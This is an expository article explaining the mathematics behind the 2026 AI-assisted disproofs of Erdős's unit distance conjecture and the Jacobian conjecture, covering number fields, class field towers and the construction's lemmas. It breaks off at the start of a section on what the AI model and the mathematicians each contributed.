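# The 2026 disproofs of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture: what AI did and what people did

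## What were the two conjectures, and when did they fall?

Two well-known conjectures were disproved in 2026, both through work with AI models. The unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns whether certain systems of polynomials can always be reversed. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model it had not released had disproved the unit distance conjecture. On 19 or 20 July, depending on the time zone, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

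A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved, usually one they suspect is true. A single counterexample, meaning a case that satisfies the conjecture's assumptions but not its conclusion, is enough to disprove it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a short formula. Erdős's unit distance conjecture is about what happens as the number of points grows, so its counterexample is an infinite sequence of ever larger point sets.

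### Unit distances

For n points in the plane, ν(n) is the largest possible number of unit distance pairs, meaning pairs of points exactly distance 1 apart. Three points can form a triangle with all sides equal to 1, so ν(3) = 3. Four points can form two such triangles with a common side, which gives 5 pairs. No four points in the plane are all equally far from one another, so a sixth pair is impossible and ν(4) = 5. Nobody has a formula for every n, and the main question is how fast ν(n) grows.

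In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained the problem with two easy arrangements. A row of n points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has one neighbour to its right and one above it, except at the edges. Counting a different distance in the same grid gives more pairs. In the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and the coordinates can be swapped or negated. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns those into unit distances, which gives about 6n pairs in a large grid. The distance √65 gives 16 neighbours, and √325 gives 24.

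Erdős let the chosen distance grow with the grid. He took whole numbers m that are sums of two squares in very many ways and counted the pairs of grid points √m apart. Rescaling the grid so that √m becomes 1 gives at least n^(1+c/log log n) pairs at unit distance, for some constant c > 0.

The exponent 1 + c/log log n falls towards 1 as n grows, but extremely slowly, because log log n grows so slowly. With natural logarithms, log log n is about 5.4 when n is 10^100 and about 7.7 when n is 10^1000. For large enough n, Erdős's grid gives more unit distances than any fixed multiple of n, but fewer than n^1.01.

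Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that ν(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. Equivalently, for every ε > 0, ν(n) is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A disproof therefore needs a fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many values of n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+ε) unit distance pairs. OpenAI's model produced such point sets.

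Erdős also proved the first upper bound on ν(n), and the proof is short. The neighbours of a point, meaning the points at distance 1 from it, lie on the unit circle around it. Two different unit circles cross at most twice, so any two of the n points have at most two common neighbours. Suppose the points have d neighbours on average. Counting the pairs of neighbours around each point then gives a total of at least n·d(d − 1)/2. There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, and each is counted at most twice, so d is at most roughly √(2n). Therefore ν(n) is at most a constant times n^(3/2), written O(n^(3/2)).

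In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered this to O(n^(4/3)). For a million points, ignoring constants, that reduces the bound from a billion pairs to a hundred million. László Székely and others later found shorter proofs, but nobody has found a smaller exponent. *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms* (Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, 2023) gives part of the reason in its survey of the problem's history. The proofs of the 1984 bound also work for many other ways of measuring distance, as long as the curve that replaces the unit circle contains no straight piece. Pavel Valtr constructed one such curve for which the number of unit distances can reach the order of n^(4/3). A proof of a smaller exponent for ordinary distance therefore has to use some property of the circle that Valtr's curve lacks.

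### Why most experts believed Erdős

Before May 2026, the exponent was known only to lie between 1 and 4/3, and most experts expected it to be 1. Nine mathematicians explained why in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to OpenAI's proof. Some of those reasons look weak in hindsight.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, points out that Erdős consistently believed the upper bound and that nobody improved on his grid for decades. Erdős offered $300 for an answer in 1982 and $500 by 1995, and he would have paid for a disproof as readily as for a proof. But Bloom thinks people probably spent most of their effort trying to prove the bound. If so, the long absence of a counterexample was weak evidence that none existed. Timothy Gowers had given the problem a little thought and never considered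 trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman briefly looked for a counterexample and made no progress.

Gowers had a further reason, which came from a related problem in the same 1946 paper by Erdős. That problem asks for the smallest number of different distances that n points can have. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, so if no distance occurs more than n^(1+o(1)) times, as the unit distance conjecture implies, there must be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz later proved a bound of that strength, at least a constant times n/log n. It was natural to expect a proof of the stronger unit distance conjecture to follow in time, but proving a consequence of a conjecture gives little logical support to the conjecture itself.

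The most technical evidence came from studying other definitions of distance. A norm is a rule for measuring length, and it is determined by its unit ball, the set of all points at distance at most 1 from the origin. For Euclidean distance this is a round disc; other norms have other convex shapes, symmetric about the origin. Matoušek (2010), in *The number of unit distances is almost linear for most norms*, proved that for most norms in the plane the maximum number of unit distances is at most a constant times n log n log log n. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann lowered this bound to n log₂ n. They also showed that every norm allows about half that many for large n, so the new bound could be lowered by at most a factor of about two. "Most" here means all norms outside a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets, each so sparse that every region of the space of norms contains a smaller region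 free of it.

Both bounds are far below n^(1+ε), so a typical norm obeys Erdős's conjecture. OpenAI's announcement cites these bounds as evidence for the conjecture. But the Euclidean norm was already a known exception to them, because Erdős's grid has more than n log₂ n unit distances once n is large. *More unit distances in arbitrary norms* (2024) also notes that the Euclidean norm must have some special property that lets it produce more unit distances than typical norms do.

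The proof by Alon, Bucić and Sauermann gives a good idea of what that property is. They show that a set with too many unit distances forces a coincidence, in which adding fractional multiples of a few unit vectors produces many other unit vectors. This cannot happen for most norms, but it happens often for the Euclidean norm, whose unit vectors form a circle. For example, the vector (3/5, 4/5) has length 1 and equals 3/5 of (1, 0) plus 4/5 of (0, 1), and other right triangles with whole-number sides give more examples. The theorems therefore settled the question for norms without such coincidences but left it open for the Euclidean norm, the one Erdős had asked about. The 2026 point sets use coincidences of this kind in number systems larger than the fractions.

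### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point and returns a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, F(x, y) = (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). It slides each horizontal line sideways by the square of its height. The map (u, v) ↦ (u − v², v) slides the lines back, so F has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. The map (x, y) ↦ (x², y) has no inverse of any kind, because it sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point.

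The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches or squeezes space near a point. It is the determinant of a square table of the map's partial derivatives, with one row for each output coordinate and one column for each variable. For F the rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), and the determinant is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1, so F preserves area everywhere, even though it bends shapes. For (x², y) the determinant is 2x, which is zero along the line x = 0, where the map folds the plane over. Wherever the determinant is not zero, a standard theorem of calculus guarantees that the map sends different nearby points to different places, but the theorem does not rule out two points far from each other landing in the same place.

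The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map from n-dimensional complex space to itself whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. For n = 1 this is trivial, since a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant has the form ax + b. The converse is easy to prove for every n. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, their composition is the identity, so by the chain rule their Jacobian determinants multiply to 1. Both determinants are polynomials, so they must be constants.

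The Jacobian conjecture concerns only polynomial maps, and the same statement is false if exponentials are allowed. The map (x, y) ↦ (e^x, y·e^(−x)) has Jacobian determinant 1 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to (1, 0). By a known theorem, a polynomial map from complex space to itself has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two points to the same image. A counterexample therefore needed only to be a polynomial map with constant nonzero determinant that sends two different points to the same image. Either property is easy to arrange without the other.

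Ludwig Kraus had stated the two-variable case in 1884, with an incorrect proof, and Keller's 1939 paper considered any number of variables. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both eminent in the field, later claimed proofs that contained subtle errors, as Melissa Lee recounts in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. In 1998 the Fields medallist Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his list of 18 mathematical problems for the next century.

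Some partial results remain true. Keller showed that if a polynomial map with a constant nonzero determinant has an inverse made of quotients of polynomials, that inverse must be polynomial. Stuart Sui-Sheng Wang proved the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and there is a short argument for it. For such a map F, F(a) − F(b) equals the table of partial derivatives at the midpoint of a and b, applied to the vector a − b. If the determinant is never zero, the result is zero only when a = b, so F never sends two different points to the same point.

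Hyman Bass, Edwin Connell and David Wright showed in 1982 that proving the Jacobian conjecture for cubic maps in every dimension would prove it in full. Their reduction lowers the degree by adding variables, so it didn't help anyone working only in dimension two or three. In 1983, Tzuong-Tsieng Moh used a computer-assisted argument to confirm the conjecture for maps in two variables up to degree 100. Neither result ruled out a counterexample of modest degree in three variables, and Alpöge's map is one. It has degree 7 and Jacobian determinant −2, and it sends three different points to the same point, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) confirms by direct computation.

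Opinion on the Jacobian conjecture was less settled than on Erdős's. Arno van den Essen in 1997, Moh in 1998 and Edward Formanek in 2011 all raised the possibility that it was true in two variables but false in general.

In 1994, Sergey Pinchuk disproved a stronger statement, the strong real Jacobian conjecture, which said that a real polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is never zero cannot send different points to the same point. His counterexample is a map of the real plane with components of degree 10 and 25. It does not disprove Keller's conjecture, which requires the determinant to be constant, because Pinchuk's determinant varies. Over the real numbers, a polynomial such as 1 + x² can vary without ever reaching zero. Over the complex numbers, every nonconstant polynomial is zero somewhere (1 + x² is zero at x = i), so a determinant that is never zero must be constant. Pinchuk's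 determinant therefore has complex zeros.

### The dates

OpenAI published the unit distance proof, the announcement and the companion paper on 20 May 2026. Sources differ by a day on when the Jacobian conjecture was disproved. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) gives 19 July, while Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces Alpöge's post on X with the date 20 July. Alpöge thanked Claude Fable 5 in the post for working during the football World Cup final, which took place on 19 July, and late evening that day in the United States was already 20 July in Europe. The disproof covers every dimension from three upwards, since one can add variables and leave them unchanged. The two-variable case, which Kraus wrote down, was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu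 brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

Two events of April 2026 are easy to confuse with the unit distance result. On 16 April Bloom included the unit distance problem, then still unsolved, in a blog post titled "Top 10 Erdős Problems". Around the same time Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used a single prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a different Erdős problem, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* brought his solution to a wider public late that month.

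## How can points be arranged to beat the square grid?

The point sets that disproved Erdős's conjecture generalise his own grid. They produce equal distances in almost the same way, but use a richer kind of number in place of the whole numbers.

### Why the grid stalls

A grid point has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because a step of a across and b up has that length when a² + b² = 65, which has 16 whole-number solutions: (±1, ±8), (±4, ±7) and the same pairs in reverse order. Each pair of neighbours includes two points, so a large grid of n points, rescaled to make this distance 1, has about 8n unit distance pairs.

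The number 65 works well because it is 5 · 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. By a classical theorem, a product of k different primes of this kind can be written as a sum of two squares in 4 · 2^k ways, counting changes of sign and order as different. Multiplying 65 by the next such prime, 17, gives 1105, which equals 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². With changes of sign and order, these give 32 solutions and therefore about 16n pairs.

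Each additional prime doubles the number of neighbours, but it also makes the steps longer, which requires a larger grid. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances* limits the step to a tenth of the grid's side, so that any given step lands inside the grid from at least 81% of the points. For steps of length √m, n must then be at least about 100m. Adding a prime p multiplies m by p, so the grid must have p times as many points.

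This trade-off gets worse as the primes grow. To have n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε > 0, each point needs about n^ε neighbours, so a grid p times as large should have p^ε times as many neighbours per point. Each new prime only doubles the number of neighbours, which is too little once p exceeds 2^(1/ε), or 1024 for ε = 0.1. Only finitely many primes are below this limit, and every new prime after them lowers the exponent.

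The size of the primes determines the exact rate. The product of the first k suitable primes has a logarithm of about k log k, so a grid of n points can use about log n/log log n of them. Each point then has about n^(log 2/log log n) neighbours. Over all n points, this gives Erdős's bound n^(1+c/log log n), with c close to log 2, or 0.69. Using the same prime several times does not help much, because 5^k is a sum of two squares in only 4(k + 1) ways.

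### The grid as a number system

A point (a, b) of the plane corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. The conjugate of z = a + bi is z̄ = a − bi, and zz̄ = a² + b² is the square of the distance from z to 0. So a step of length √65 between grid points is a Gaussian integer z with zz̄ = 65.

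In the Gaussian integers, 5 and 13 each factor into a prime and its conjugate, with 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying the two gives a solution. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and the other two choices give their conjugates. Multiplying by i, −1 or −i rotates each solution by 90°, 180° or 270°, so the four choices produce all 16 steps. The factor 2^k in the theorem counts the choices between a prime and its conjugate.

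You can also get points on the unit circle, without shrinking anything, by dividing a complex number by its conjugate. The two have the same absolute value, so their quotient has absolute value 1. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5, which is the vector (3/5, 4/5).

### More choices from the same prime

The Gaussian integers belong to the number field Q(i), the set of all a + bi with a and b rational. A number field results from adding finitely many roots of polynomials to the rational numbers, and its degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to describe each element. Q(i) has degree 2. Adding √3 gives Q(i, √3), whose elements a + bi + c√3 + di√3 need four coefficients. Every number field has its own integers, which are the elements that are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1.

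In Q(i, √3) the prime 13 breaks up further than it does in the Gaussian integers:

13 = (1 + √3 + i)(1 + √3 − i)(1 − √3 + i)(1 − √3 − i).

This product contains two conjugate pairs, so there are four ways to choose one factor from each pair. One choice gives (1 + √3 + i)(1 − √3 + i) = −3 + 2i, which is a Gaussian integer. Another gives (1 + √3 + i)(1 − √3 − i) = −1 − 2√3i, which is not a Gaussian integer but also lies at distance √13 from 0.

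A prime splits completely in a number field if the number of its different prime factors there equals the degree of the field. If 13 splits completely in a suitable field of degree 2f, its factors form f conjugate pairs, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f choices. All the resulting steps have length √13, so a larger f gives more steps of the same length.

The integers of a larger field, however, are not spread out in the plane like a grid. The number 2 − √3 is about 0.27, its square is about 0.07, and its higher powers get arbitrarily close to 0. A disc of any radius R therefore contains infinitely many integers of Q(i, √3), so taking all the integers in a disc does not give a finite set of points.

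Embeddings solve this problem. An embedding is a way of reading the elements of a field as complex numbers that preserves all sums and products. Replacing √3 by −√3 everywhere preserves them because the only algebraic property of √3 is that its square is 3, which is also true of −√3. The field Q(i, √3) has four embeddings, because √3 and i can each take either sign. The four embeddings form two conjugate pairs.

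A nonzero integer of the field that is tiny in one embedding must be large in another. For example, changing the sign of √3 turns 2 − √3 into 2 + √3, about 3.73, whose powers grow. The product of a nonzero integer's values in all embeddings is a nonzero whole number, so the values cannot all be below 1 in absolute value. Choosing one embedding from each conjugate pair gives each integer f values, which are the coordinates of a point in f-dimensional complex space, C^f. These points form a lattice, a regularly spaced set like a grid but in more dimensions. Only finitely many lattice points have all f coordinates within a given bound, and keeping one coordinate of each gives a finite set in the plane.

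Limiting each of f coordinates to a disc of radius about √13 leaves roughly 13^f lattice points, apart from a factor that also grows exponentially in f. So the prime 13 gives 2^f steps but requires 13^f points. In the Gaussian integers it gives 2 steps and requires 13 points, so the ratio of the logarithms is the same and a larger field by itself gives no improvement.

Will Sawin, who wrote the companion paper with Alon and seven others, says people missed the construction partly because, for any fixed field, using more and more primes leads back to Erdős's bound. Someone doing the calculation would therefore see no reason to try a field of higher degree.

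*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, gives a rough formula for the exponent. If the primes have size about T, the exponent should be about 1 + log 2/log T, whatever the degree of the number field. Erdős used a single field, where n can grow only by using more primes, so T grows and the exponent falls toward 1. OpenAI's model instead kept the primes fixed and made n grow by using fields of ever larger degree, so T does not change and the exponent can stay above 1.

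The formula leaves out two losses. The lattices may become sparser as the degree increases, and factorisation into primes may fail. Either loss can grow exponentially with f, as fast as the gain, so a proof has to control both.

The fields must also ensure that a unit step has absolute value 1 in every embedding. Otherwise, a step of length 1 in the chosen plane could be enormous in another coordinate and leave the bounded region. The proof uses CM fields, in which an element with absolute value 1 in one complex embedding has absolute value 1 in all of them. The fields in the proof have the form L(i), where L is totally real, meaning that all its embeddings give real numbers. For example, Q(i, √3) has this form with L = Q(√3). In every embedding, conjugation replaces i by −i and leaves L unchanged, so if ww̄ = 1 in one embedding, the same equation holds in the others.

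### Finding elements of absolute value 1

In the Gaussian integers, factorisation into primes is unique up to order and factors such as i or −1. Many number fields lack this property. In the integers of Q(√−5), for example, 6 equals both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four numbers can be factorised further.

Number theorists repair this with ideals. An ideal is a set of integers of the field that contains the sum of any two of its members and all multiples of each member by integers of the field. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, but some ideals are not of this form. Every nonzero ideal is a product of prime ideals in exactly one way. So in a general field, choosing between a prime factor and its conjugate means choosing between prime ideals. The product may be an ideal that no single number generates, but a step in the plane has to be a number.

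The class number h(K) of a field K measures how serious this problem is. Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by a number from the field gives the other, and h(K) is the number of classes. It is always finite, and it is 1 exactly when every ideal consists of the multiples of one number, as in the Gaussian integers.

The companion paper's Lemma 2.2 produces numbers despite the class number. For a CM field K, the construction goes as follows.

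1. Take prime ideals P₁, …, Pₛ, chosen so that none of them is the conjugate of itself or of another one, and positive whole numbers k₁, …, kₛ.
2. For each j, take a copies of Pⱼ and kⱼ − a copies of its conjugate, where a can be anything from 0 to kⱼ. Multiplying these together for all j gives (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)⋯(kₛ + 1) different ideals.
3. These ideals fall into at most h(K) classes. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least (k₁ + 1)⋯(kₛ + 1)/h(K) of them.
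4. Fix one ideal I in that class. For every ideal J from the list in the same class, there is a number α with J = αI. Set w = α/ᾱ.

Each w is a number divided by its conjugate, so it has absolute value 1, and in a CM field this holds in every embedding. Every ideal in the list has the same product with its conjugate, so αᾱ generates the trivial ideal. It follows that w generates the same ideal as α². That ideal determines J, so different ideals J give different w. The lemma therefore gives at least (k₁ + 1)⋯(kₛ + 1)/h(K) elements of absolute value 1.

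The construction uses α/ᾱ rather than the simpler α because αᾱ need not equal 1. It can be a number like 2 + √3, which generates the trivial ideal because its inverse, 2 − √3, is also an algebraic integer. Dividing α by ᾱ always gives a number of absolute value 1.

The Gaussian integers give the simplest example of the lemma. Let P be the ideal of multiples of 2 + i and let k = 1, so the list contains only P and its conjugate. With the conjugate as the fixed ideal, P gives α = (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 and w = α² = (−7 + 24i)/25. The fixed ideal gives w = 1, so there are two elements of absolute value 1, which agrees with the formula.

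The elements w are usually not integers, but they have a common denominator. If all the prime ideals come from one completely split prime p, and all the exponents equal k, then p^(2k) · w is always an integer of the field. In the example, the denominator is 5² = 25. The denominator depends on p and k but not on the degree of the field.

This can also be expressed in terms of sums of two squares. Alon and colleagues point out that, for some fixed whole number D, there is an infinite sequence of totally real fields in which the number of ways to write 4D² as a sum of two squares grows exponentially with the degree of the field. In any single field, the number of ways grows more slowly than every positive power of D as D increases.

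### Cutting a window and projecting

Projecting a high-dimensional set to the plane is an easy way to get some unit distances. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an edited version of the model's working text, contains a simple case. Take d unit vectors in general directions and form the sum of every subset, which gives n = 2^d points. Adding or removing one vector moves a point by distance 1, so each point has d neighbours and there are ½n log₂ n unit distance pairs. That is fewer than the grid gives for large n, because each new direction needs a new dimension, while the grid fits many directions into two dimensions. The lattices from CM fields also have many dimensions, but the number of unit steps in them can grow exponentially with the dimension.

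The companion paper's Lemma 2.1 turns such a lattice into a planar set. It concerns a lattice Λ in C^f with the following properties:

- At least u^f vectors of Λ have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. These are the unit steps.
- Every nonzero vector of Λ has at least one coordinate of absolute value δ or more, where 0 < δ ≤ 1.
- The volume of space per lattice point is at most (vδ²)^f.
- No two points of Λ have the same value in one particular coordinate, the one that gives the projection.

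The number u measures how plentiful the unit steps are, and v measures how sparse the lattice is relative to its spacing δ. For some R ≥ 2, the window of radius R is the set of points in C^f whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R, which is a product of f discs. After a suitable shift of the whole lattice, the planar set P contains the chosen coordinate of every lattice point in the window.

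To count the unit distance pairs, look at the smaller window of radius R − 1. It has volume (π(R − 1)²)^f, so averaged over all shifts of the lattice it contains at least (π(R − 1)²/(vδ²))^f lattice points. Some shift reaches this average. A unit step changes each coordinate by exactly 1 in absolute value, so a point in the smaller window is still in the larger one after any of the u^f steps. Every step projects to a segment of length 1 in the plane. Since R − 1 is at least R/2, and each pair can arise from both ends, this gives

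2ν(P) ≥ (πuR²/(4vδ²))^f,

where ν(P) is the number of unit distance pairs in P.

A packing argument limits the number of points. Put a small product of discs of radius δ/2 around every lattice point in the window. Any two lattice points differ by at least δ in some coordinate, so these small regions do not overlap. All of them fit inside a window of radius 3R/2. Comparing volumes gives

|P| ≤ (9R²/δ²)^f.

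If X = πuR²/(4vδ²) is larger than Y = 9R²/δ², then X = Y^(1+ε) for some ε > 0, so 2ν(P) ≥ X^f = (Y^f)^(1+ε) ≥ |P|^(1+ε). This ε depends on u, v, δ and R but not on f. If infinitely many lattices with growing f share the same u, v and δ, they give ever larger point sets with the same exponent above 1. A slightly smaller ε absorbs the factor of 2 for large enough point sets.

When does X exceed Y? Both contain R²/δ², which cancels, and the condition becomes πu/(4v) > 9, or

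u > 36v/π.

The number of unit steps, per dimension, must therefore be about 11.5 times the sparseness v of the lattice. This condition does not depend on the spacing δ. A huge common denominator makes δ tiny and the point sets huge, and it brings the exponent closer to 1 but cannot bring it down to 1.

### What the fields must provide

For the lattice of integers of K, the volume per lattice point is (rd(K)/2)^f, where rd(K) is the root discriminant. The discriminant is a whole number that measures how thinly a field's integers are spread. The root discriminant is its absolute value raised to the power 1/degree, which makes fields of different degrees comparable. Suppose rd(K) is at most some number r for every field in the sequence. The unit steps have the common denominator D = p^(2k), so dividing every lattice point by D gives a lattice that contains them, with δ = 1/D and v = r/2.

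The class number is also under control. For fields of degree 4 or more, h(K) is at most the absolute value of the discriminant, which is at most r^(2f). A completely split prime p gives f conjugate pairs of prime ideals, and Lemma 2.2 with every exponent equal to k gives at least (k + 1)^f/r^(2f) elements of absolute value 1. Hence u = (k + 1)/r², and the condition u > 36v/π becomes

k + 1 > 18r³/π.

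Since k can be any positive whole number, this is easy to satisfy as long as r does not grow with the degree. It remains to find infinitely many totally real fields L, of arbitrarily large degree, such that the root discriminants of the fields L(i) all stay below one fixed bound and one fixed prime p splits completely in every L(i).

Obvious choices of L do not work. For example, adding the square roots of more and more primes gives totally real fields of unlimited degree, but their root discriminants also grow without limit. They grow because each new square root makes a new prime ramify, which means that the prime's factorization in the field has a repeated factor, as in 3 = (√3)² in Q(√3). Only ramified primes divide the discriminant.

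The remedy is to fix a finite set T of odd primes and allow only those primes to ramify in L. For the 2-power fields in the simplified proof, the root discriminant of L is then at most the product of the primes in T, whatever the degree. A chain of ever larger fields with such a limit on ramification is called a class field tower. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that infinite towers exist. This was not obvious, because a fixed set of ramified primes might have allowed only finitely many fields.

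### The Golod–Shafarevich criterion

Their criterion turns the question into a count of symmetries. A symmetry of a number field is a rearrangement of its elements that preserves addition and multiplication. Q(√3) has two symmetries, one that changes nothing and one that exchanges √3 and −√3. The relevant fields are Galois, so each has exactly as many symmetries as its degree. If the symmetries of a whole tower form an infinite group, the degrees of its fields have no upper limit.

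Generators are symmetries that can be combined to produce all the others, and relations are equations between them, such as "doing g twice changes nothing". With few relations, the group is large. The criterion applies to groups built up from finite groups whose sizes are powers of one prime. A nontrivial group of this kind is infinite if it needs d generators and at most d²/4 relations. For comparison, the field Q(√5, √13, √17, √21, √33) has 32 symmetries and needs 5 generators. Describing this finite group takes 15 relations: 5 because doing any generator twice changes nothing, and 10 because the order of the generators in each pair does not matter.

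Alon and colleagues use this same field as the bottom of their example. They take T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17} and consider all totally real Galois fields whose degree is a power of 2 and in which only primes from T ramify. The number of generators equals the number of independent square roots that such fields can contain. The square roots √5, √13 and √17 are allowed because 5, 13 and 17 leave remainder 1 on division by 4. Adding √3, √7 or √11 would make 2 ramify, because 3, 7 and 11 leave remainder 3. But 21 = 3 · 7 and 33 = 3 · 11 leave remainder 1, so √21 and √33 are also allowed. This gives 5 generators, and a theorem of Shafarevich shows that there are at most 5 relations.

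The prime p = 101 must also split completely in every field of the tower. Every unramified prime has an associated symmetry, its Frobenius element, which changes nothing exactly when the prime splits completely. Adding the relation that the Frobenius element of 101 changes nothing therefore leaves only the fields where 101 splits completely.

The new relation does not make any of the generators superfluous, because 101 already splits completely in the bottom field. It splits because 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 are all squares modulo 101; for instance, 45² = 2025 = 20 · 101 + 5. So the group still needs 5 generators and has at most 6 relations. Since 6 is less than 25/4 = 6.25, the group is infinite. A second split prime would raise the bound to 7 relations, and the criterion would no longer apply to this T.

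Adding i to each field gives the CM fields. The prime 101 still splits completely, because −1 is also a square modulo 101 (10² = 100 ≡ −1). The prime 2 may now ramify, and the root discriminant is at most r = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 = 510,510. Both lemmas therefore apply with the same constants to infinitely many fields, which completes the disproof.

Before 2026, Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had proved a much stronger result about such towers. They showed that infinitely many primes can split completely in every layer of a tower with bounded root discriminant. *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), which applies these towers to another problem, calls their result the main driving force behind the unit distance construction. It traces the underlying method to earlier work by Jacques Martinet and by Hajir and Maire.

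### How far above 1?

With r = 510,510, the smallest k that satisfies the condition is about 7.6 · 10^17. The common denominator is 101^(2k). The exponent is about 1 + 6.24 · 10^(−38), which is enough for a disproof.

The excess is this small partly because Alon and colleagues stop at the first k that works, where u exceeds 36v/π by less than one part in 10^18. With a k about 2.7 times as large, the same formula gives an excess of about 2.6 · 10^(−20). This is still small mainly because the denominator is still extremely large. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached an exponent above 1.014.

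These sets are far too large to draw. In the companion paper's example, the number of points has more than 10^18 digits. The guaranteed exponent 1 + 6.24 · 10^(−38) exceeds Erdős's 1 + c/log log n only when log log n is above roughly 10^37, so Erdős's formula gives the better guarantee for every n that could occur in practice.

The proof also does not give coordinates for the points. The pigeonhole principle shows that some ideal class contains many ideals, but not which class. The averaging argument shows that a good shift of the lattice exists, but not how to find it. The Golod–Shafarevich criterion shows that the tower is infinite, but does not list its fields.

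### The model's original argument

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* reproduces in full the proof that OpenAI's model wrote. Like the simplified proof, the model's proof uses the pigeonhole principle to find elements of absolute value 1, cuts out a window and projects. But it uses a different tower and many split primes, each only once.

The construction begins with ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3, and a totally real field F of degree 3 in which exactly these primes ramify. It then uses a tower of extensions of F whose layers have 3-power degree over F and no further ramification, so every layer has the same root discriminant as F. The tower's Galois group needs d generators, where d is at least ℓ − 1, and the number of relations is at most d plus a constant. For large ℓ, the number of relations is far below d²/4, which leaves room to add many more.

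The model used part of that margin to make t primes split completely in every layer, with t about d²/100. Each of these primes already splits into three in F, and each of the three requires its own relation, so this adds about 3d²/100 relations. The total stays below d²/4 when ℓ is large, so the tower is infinite.

Taking k = 1 in Lemma 2.2 uses each split prime once, so each conjugate pair of prime ideals gives two choices. A layer of degree f has tf such pairs, which give 2^(tf) choices. The class number is at most H^f, where log H is at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. But t grows at least like ℓ², so t log 2 exceeds log H once ℓ is large enough. The number of elements of absolute value 1 then grows exponentially with f.

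This argument depends on comparing two growth rates, because a larger ℓ provides more split primes but also allows a larger class number. Alon and colleagues consider it unnecessarily subtle in retrospect. In their version, which follows an idea of Sawin's, the tower and its single split prime stay fixed while k increases. A larger k gives more choices for each conjugate pair and leaves the bound on the class number unchanged. It also increases the denominator, but this does not affect whether the exponent exceeds 1.

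One technical advantage of 3-power towers is that all their layers are automatically totally real. If a real field acquired complex embeddings higher up in the tower, complex conjugation would give a symmetry of order 2, meaning that applying it twice changes nothing. A group whose size is a power of 3 has no such element. In a 2-power tower, one has to require that the layers be totally real. The model's answer gives avoiding complications of this kind as the reason for using 3. Even so, Alon and colleagues found that 2-power towers, which Victor Wang suggested, are a little simpler to write down.

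The model's geometric step needs only u > 1, while Lemma 2.1 needs u > 36v/π. This weaker condition is enough because the model uses a window so wide that a unit step carries only a small fraction of each disc outside it, and compares the number of pairs with the number of points for the same shift of the lattice. The companion paper's cruder estimate still works because increasing k makes u as large as necessary.

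The original proof gives no numerical value for its exponent. Sawin notes that one could work out the value, but it would probably be only very slightly above 1.

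## What did OpenAI's model do on the unit distance problem, and what did mathematicians do?

OpenAI's model wrote the original proof in response to a single prompt, and by all accounts nobody guided it while it worked. People chose the problem, confirmed the proof was correct, simplified it and improved the exponent. Earlier mathematicians had developed most of the number theory the model used.

### From the prompt to the proof

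OpenAI tested a new model on a collection of Erdős problems to find out whether its models could contribute to research. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built software around it to search through proof strategies.

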